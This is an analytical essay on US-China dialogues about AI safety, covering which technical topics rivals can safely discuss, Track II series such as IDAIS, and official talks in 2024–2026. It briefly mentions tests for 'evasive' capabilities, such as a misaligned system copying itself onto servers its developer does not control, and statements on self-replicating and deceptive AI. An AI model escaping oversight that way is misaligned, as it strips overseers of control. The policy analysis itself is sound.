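| Technical safety methods | Anomaly detection | Better ways to train on human feedback |
| Model evaluations | How much access auditors should have | How to test for offensive capabilities |

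For technical methods, the main consideration is capabilities externalities, or how much a safety technique also makes a system more useful or powerful. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. This can make a model safer, but it also makes it better at following instructions, including those of a hostile military. Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour or inputs very different from the training data. It adds little to performance and can even make a system less useful by raising false alarms. Discussing either topic could still reveal information about participants' own systems if they describe them.

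The basic methods for training models on human feedback are no longer much of a secret. Bengio and colleagues describe open-source projects that release data, code and training recipes for them, so the concern now is mainly about unpublished improvements. Techniques for preventing misuse are also a problem, because the two countries disagree about what counts as misuse. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a better filter for dangerous requests might also make censorship more effective.

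Evaluations are sensitive because testers may prompt or retrain a model until it shows a dangerous skill, and a rival could use the same method to get that skill for itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example of how testing methods can improve a system. Telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in evaluations, but it also improved performance on many tasks, and some developers have built the instruction into their products. By contrast, participants can discuss auditors' independence and access without explaining how to draw dangerous skills out of a model.

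Guest and Williams are more willing to share tests for "evasive" capabilities, which would help a misaligned system escape human oversight, because a rival would struggle to use those capabilities as weapons. This distinction looks weak because one of their examples is a system copying itself onto a server its developer does not control, and if that involves breaking in, the test also measures hacking. They admit that tests for evasive capabilities could help people build better AI agents of any kind.

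It is easier to tell what is safe to discuss about non-proliferation. A laboratory can say that it delays publishing certain results without helping anyone obtain them, but explaining how it protects its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, could help a thief. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could still develop common standards for weight security while keeping their own measures confidential, as countries already do for cryptography.

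Discussing even a topic on the safer side of the table can reveal secrets. If a participant mentions that a developer has started testing for a particular dangerous capability, others may infer that its latest model could have that capability. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone create biological weapons. The companies disclosed this themselves, but if an employee had mentioned the extra safeguards at a dialogue first, listeners could have guessed the reason. It is safer to discuss what should trigger a precaution than who has already adopted it.

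Guest and Williams acknowledge that the test excludes non-public evidence about new dangers, even though such evidence would often make discussions more productive.

### Topics old and new

The 2023 report also listed safety measures that participants might discuss. Under its central plan, national regulators would license the training of highly capable models, developers would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, and governments would track large clusters of AI chips to spot unlicensed training.

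Guest and colleagues added five practices for laboratories: risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, audits by third parties, restrictions on how people can use powerful models, and "red teaming", in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 98 per cent of respondents agreed with each practice. The experts all seem to have been Western, and the survey described the practices abstractly, which may have made agreement easier. Guest and colleagues therefore wanted to use dialogues to find out whether Chinese experts agreed and to make the practices more concrete.

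Some of these ideas have since become common. By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frameworks describing the tests and safeguards they intend to use as their models improve, more than double the number a year earlier. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Western regulation now includes such policies. Chinese laboratories acknowledged testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically, although the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations were getting closer to American and British ones. Chip tracking has moved more slowly and was still a recommendation in *The Closing Window* in August 2026. A dialogue today can therefore spend less time on whether laboratories should test their models and more on how to make the results comparable across countries.

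In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) chose topics by looking for common ground. They collected 44 government and corporate documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance approach each discussed, then rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

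Overlap was strong on the risks of unreliable systems, the risks of telling users too little about how a system works, bringing different stakeholders together, and using AI to improve safety. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, and licensing or registration. Topics with moderate overlap could still involve large differences. One Chinese safety benchmark grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce, whereas US documents focused on how much AI would help someone make a weapon. US documents favoured outside audits, but Chinese ones treated them more as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves.

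Risk assessments had only weak overlap, even though nearly all of Schuett's experts supported them, so the Western consensus may not extend to China. Chinese experts don't necessarily oppose risk assessments, since a weak rating can also reflect a different understanding or emphasis.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments handle the most sensitive subjects, including tests for capabilities relevant to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state groups. They would leave reliability, robustness and adversarial testing to technical standards bodies, and have industry groups work with Chinese companies on labelling AI-generated content. For unofficial dialogues, they suggest thresholds based on computing power, systems for registering models, and using AI to make AI safer. That last topic has strong overlap, but it needs checking against Guest and Williams's test,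 because methods for automating safety research might also help automate capabilities research.

The American half of the comparison is now dated. Of the 189 US passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which featured heavily, is no longer in force. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Agreement that AI should be reliable is an easy starting point, but it is quite different from discussing catastrophic risks, as Guest and colleagues want participants to do.

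Bucknall and colleagues instead ask which technical work rivals could safely do together. They consider whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They judge cooperation to be harder on shared infrastructure and evaluations than on safety protocols and verification (ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it).

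Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, though countries may try to shape them to suit their own interests. Verification can confirm a specific claim without revealing much else. For example, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a partner might build a way to cheat into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws.

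Sharing safety technology itself also has a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar case for AI, comparing such cooperation to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. Citing Bucknall and colleagues, it says competitors could cooperate on certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

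## Political costs and results of dialogues with China

A dialogue can harm its participants even if no information leaks. Guest and colleagues worry that a poorly managed one could leave people who care about safety with less influence over AI. Some observers may think it illegitimate, or even treacherous, to meet people from a rival country. Officials may think that participants are trying to make foreign policy without permission, and turn against them or the AI safety field as a whole. The dialogue itself can also gain a bad reputation, as Pugwash did.

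Guest and colleagues' main remedy is to argue that an AI catastrophe could affect everyone, so each country benefits if AI developers in the other understand the dangers, and that rivals have often talked to reduce shared risks. They think these arguments should often be enough to rebut critics. That seems optimistic, since Pugwash scientists could make the same arguments about nuclear war and still came under suspicion.

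The other remedies address how the meeting looks to outsiders. Organisers can present it as not meant to help one country over another. Facilitators can make clear that participants represent only themselves, and steer them away from discussing the wider relationship between their countries. Inviting people with varied views and nationalities also helps, although Guest and colleagues note that varied views presumably help less if the list of participants is secret.

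All this is hard to reconcile with the advice to choose well-connected people, since a former official who briefs old colleagues doesn't look much like a private individual. Meeting officials beforehand, as the Americans in the Thailand talks did, makes a charge of freelancing hard to sustain, but Guest and colleagues don't list this remedy. It may also lead Chinese participants to treat the Americans as messengers.

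Chinese participants can lose influence too. A recent op-ed in Chinese state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A Chinese scientist who supports limits on training powerful models after attending a dialogue could seem to be helping that blockade.

### The case against talking to Beijing

Other critics object that talks may help the Chinese government, regardless of how they affect participants' reputations. Guest and colleagues don't develop these objections, which are mostly about official talks.

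In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026), Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, describes the hawks' view that China has little reason to give anything up and that long negotiations delay changes to a status quo that often suits it. Both governments may even prefer talks that achieve nothing, because talks give them something to announce after a difficult summit, make them look like responsible powers and put off binding rules. Critics also point to China's slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments. Kimmel's own example of a failed promise is a 2015 agreement that neither country would knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping its companies compete. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, so nobody could enforce the agreement.

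Another worry is that Washington will give up something valuable in exchange for safety promises. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda of that year's Beijing summit but argued against any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax export controls on advanced chips in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. The worry has some basis, since an article published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) says that progress in the official talks would in practice require avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions beforehand. If the US government accepted this condition, it would be making a concession just to get the talks started.

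McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He still recommends a narrow dialogue, combined with maximum pressure through export controls. He and Kimmel therefore disagree less about whether to talk than about what pressure should accompany the talks.

Kimmel calls the hawks' points fair but doesn't think they make cooperation hopeless. He would leave export controls to the economic channels where officials already discuss them. He expects no agreement on censorship, so he wants the United States to develop countermeasures and promote American AI abroad. The two countries could still cooperate on risks that threaten them both, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons. His argument holds only if officials can keep the safety talks separate from the trade talks.

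*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former officials defend safety talks as a source of valuable insight for Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade hawks, but the organiser of an unofficial dialogue would be unwise to repeat it, because it would give Chinese researchers a good reason not to attend.

The objections are weaker against Track II dialogues. Professors cannot relax export controls, although they can recommend concessions, as the Digital Economy delegates did on visas. Stalling does harm only if a government would otherwise have acted, and governments are unlikely to postpone a law because scientists are meeting. The objection about legitimacy applies more than the others. When famous Western scientists sign a statement in Shanghai, China may look more responsible than its policies justify,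 although critics can also hold those policies to the statement.

### Two series with opposite designs

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, reports twelve rounds and delegations of nearly 40 experts. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, so it didn't depend on either government's budget. The participants met discreetly in neutral countries. Their most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026.

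The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are much more public. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. The China Focus essay mentions a fifth in London, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists only four past dialogues.

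Each of those four produced a public statement, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names people who signed. The first statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, called AI safety "a global public good" and said governments should "rein in reckless competition". In Beijing, participants agreed on five red lines, including AI systems that copy themselves autonomously and AI that helps develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting dealt with misalignment and deceptive AI.

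IDAIS resembles the dialogues that Guest and colleagues recommend, partly because Heide worked on both the report and IDAIS, and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The report's advice and the design of IDAIS therefore do not independently support each other.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue focuses on military subjects, which Guest and colleagues advise AI safety dialogues to avoid. Yet it has lasted longer than IDAIS, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US administration. Brookings attributes this to mutual interest rather than trust, since both governments recognised that AI could make unintended escalation more likely. Brookings is explaining the success of a dialogue it helps organise, but the explanation makes sense for security specialists, who already see the two countries as rivals.

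The two designs also expose people to different political risks. Discretion protects Brookings participants from public attack but makes their work hard for outsiders to judge. IDAIS signatories accept publicity, and many can withstand it. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, is an emeritus professor with a Nobel Prize. A young engineer at an American AI company would have more to lose, so an organiser can infer little about whether such engineers would sign from the willingness of eminent scientists to do so.

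Most claims about the dialogues' results come from people involved in them. Brookings says participants in its dialogue explore issues before governments have settled their positions. After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policies and regulations, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese regulators read, but he also helped found IDAIS.

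Later Chinese policy is at least consistent with his claim. In September 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI. IDAIS participants had raised this risk, but so had many others, including Chinese researchers. A regulation that borrowed wording from an IDAIS statement would be better evidence.

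In the China Focus essay, Li is more sceptical about the dialogues' influence in Washington, arguing that the Americans who attend them and those who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly move in separate professional circles. For example, there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the US standards agency's work. Chinese researchers have more direct influence at home, so these dialogues may have the one-sided access that Fisher and colleagues describe.

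### Counting dialogues and polling participants

Even the number of dialogues is hard to determine. By May 2024, Concordia AI had counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Two focused on the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Kimmel cites a Concordia count of 12 in September 2026.

These figures don't show a reliable trend. The earlier figure includes Track 1.5 dialogues, while Kimmel calls his 12 "Track IIs" and mentions them in a sentence about the two years since the last official talks. If 12 is a running total since 2022, only four dialogues were added in more than two years. If it covers only the period since those talks, growth was much faster. The second figure also doesn't show how many of the 12 are about catastrophic risks.

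Kimmel also polled two groups about what an official dialogue on AI safety should discuss. One group had seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other had six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. He asked them to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks) and feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress on it).

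Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials put only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic and also saw the topics as more urgent. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics were:

- the risk that current or near-future models will help people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
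- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

None of these is misalignment, which Guest and colleagues want dialogues to focus on. Most are about misuse by someone else, which is easier for two governments to discuss because neither has to admit that it might lose control of its own systems.

The views of thirteen people whom Kimmel found through his contacts and referrals cannot show what either profession as a whole thinks. In groups this small, one official who changes a rating by one point moves the average by a seventh of a point, which could move a borderline topic across the 50 per cent threshold. The Track II group's higher scores across many topics are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a generally optimistic person will rate most topics highly.

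The poll shows that some experienced negotiators and some Track II participants disagree sharply about feasibility, but it cannot show which group is right. The negotiators have watched many talks fail, and the Track II participants have an interest in believing that talks work. An organiser could still use the result by inviting a few disappointed negotiators to say what would go wrong with each proposal.

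### The official talks

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement or cooperation project. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a more favourable account of the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, supported by technology and planning agencies, and seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to steady the relationship. The US National Security Council and State Department saw them more as a specialised channel for managing risk. By this account, holding a calm discussion of AI at all was an achievement.

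That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on this.

Official interest then faded under Trump until he visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to agree on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

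On 20 September, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's subsequent state visit to the United States, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would establish an AI dialogue, hold its next round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

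These arrangements complicate Kimmel's reply to the hawks. He wanted to keep export controls in the economic channel, away from safety, but the governments put safety in the economic channel too. This makes a chips-for-safety deal easier to propose, though it need not lead to one. The Chinese foreign ministry, which led the Geneva talks, also seems to have taken a smaller role. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that when a journalist asked on 8 October about the date of the first meeting, the ministry's spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department.

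In November, Bessent said that work on the new round had begun and that the two countries were setting up direct channels to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channels or what would happen after an alert. By early December, neither appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place.

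Even a working channel may not be enough. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line built for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### Did unofficial talks help?

The Geneva talks suggest that Track II dialogue had little influence. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, yet the US and Chinese governments arrived expecting different conversations. Telling each side what the other wants to discuss is one of the easier things an unofficial dialogue could do. Participants may have done so and been ignored by officials, but even in that case the dialogue had little effect.

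The nuclear statement is a better candidate for a result of Track II dialogue, because it concerns AI and national security, the subject of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, and came three months after the glossary. But Kimmel notes that the governments had a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, so the idea could have reached the leaders through official channels. A historian would need drafts or testimony from officials to credit Track II with the statement. Rani looked for that kind of evidence in the case of Pugwash and found only part of it.

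New AI models probably explain the 2026 agreement better than dialogues do. The Carnegie Endowment points out that models such as Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent was warning banks about AI attacks before the Beijing summit. Some Chinese experts had also argued for cooperation. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for the official talks to resume, and that former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Their remarks show that cooperation had respectable support in China, but not that these experts changed Xi's mind.

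Track II may have more influence on what officials discuss than on whether they meet. The CISS article says IDAIS and other unofficial dialogues have already covered many of the technical questions, so the main obstacle is now political. If so, another technical meeting would do little to bring the governments together, but its proposals could be useful once they are talking. Kimmel drew some of his poll topics from Siddiqui and colleagues' work on promising subjects for dialogue. He also urges governments to get closer to the margins of Track II meetings.

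Bessent gave his November speech to members of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs the Digital Economy dialogue, so organisers like these can evidently get a senior official's attention. They could use it to help with the incident channel. The governments still need to decide which events are serious enough to report, and unofficial experts could work through examples without revealing real incidents. If the governments later adopted a threshold that such a group had already published, the group's influence would be much easier to trace than any that the organisers of either series have claimed so far.
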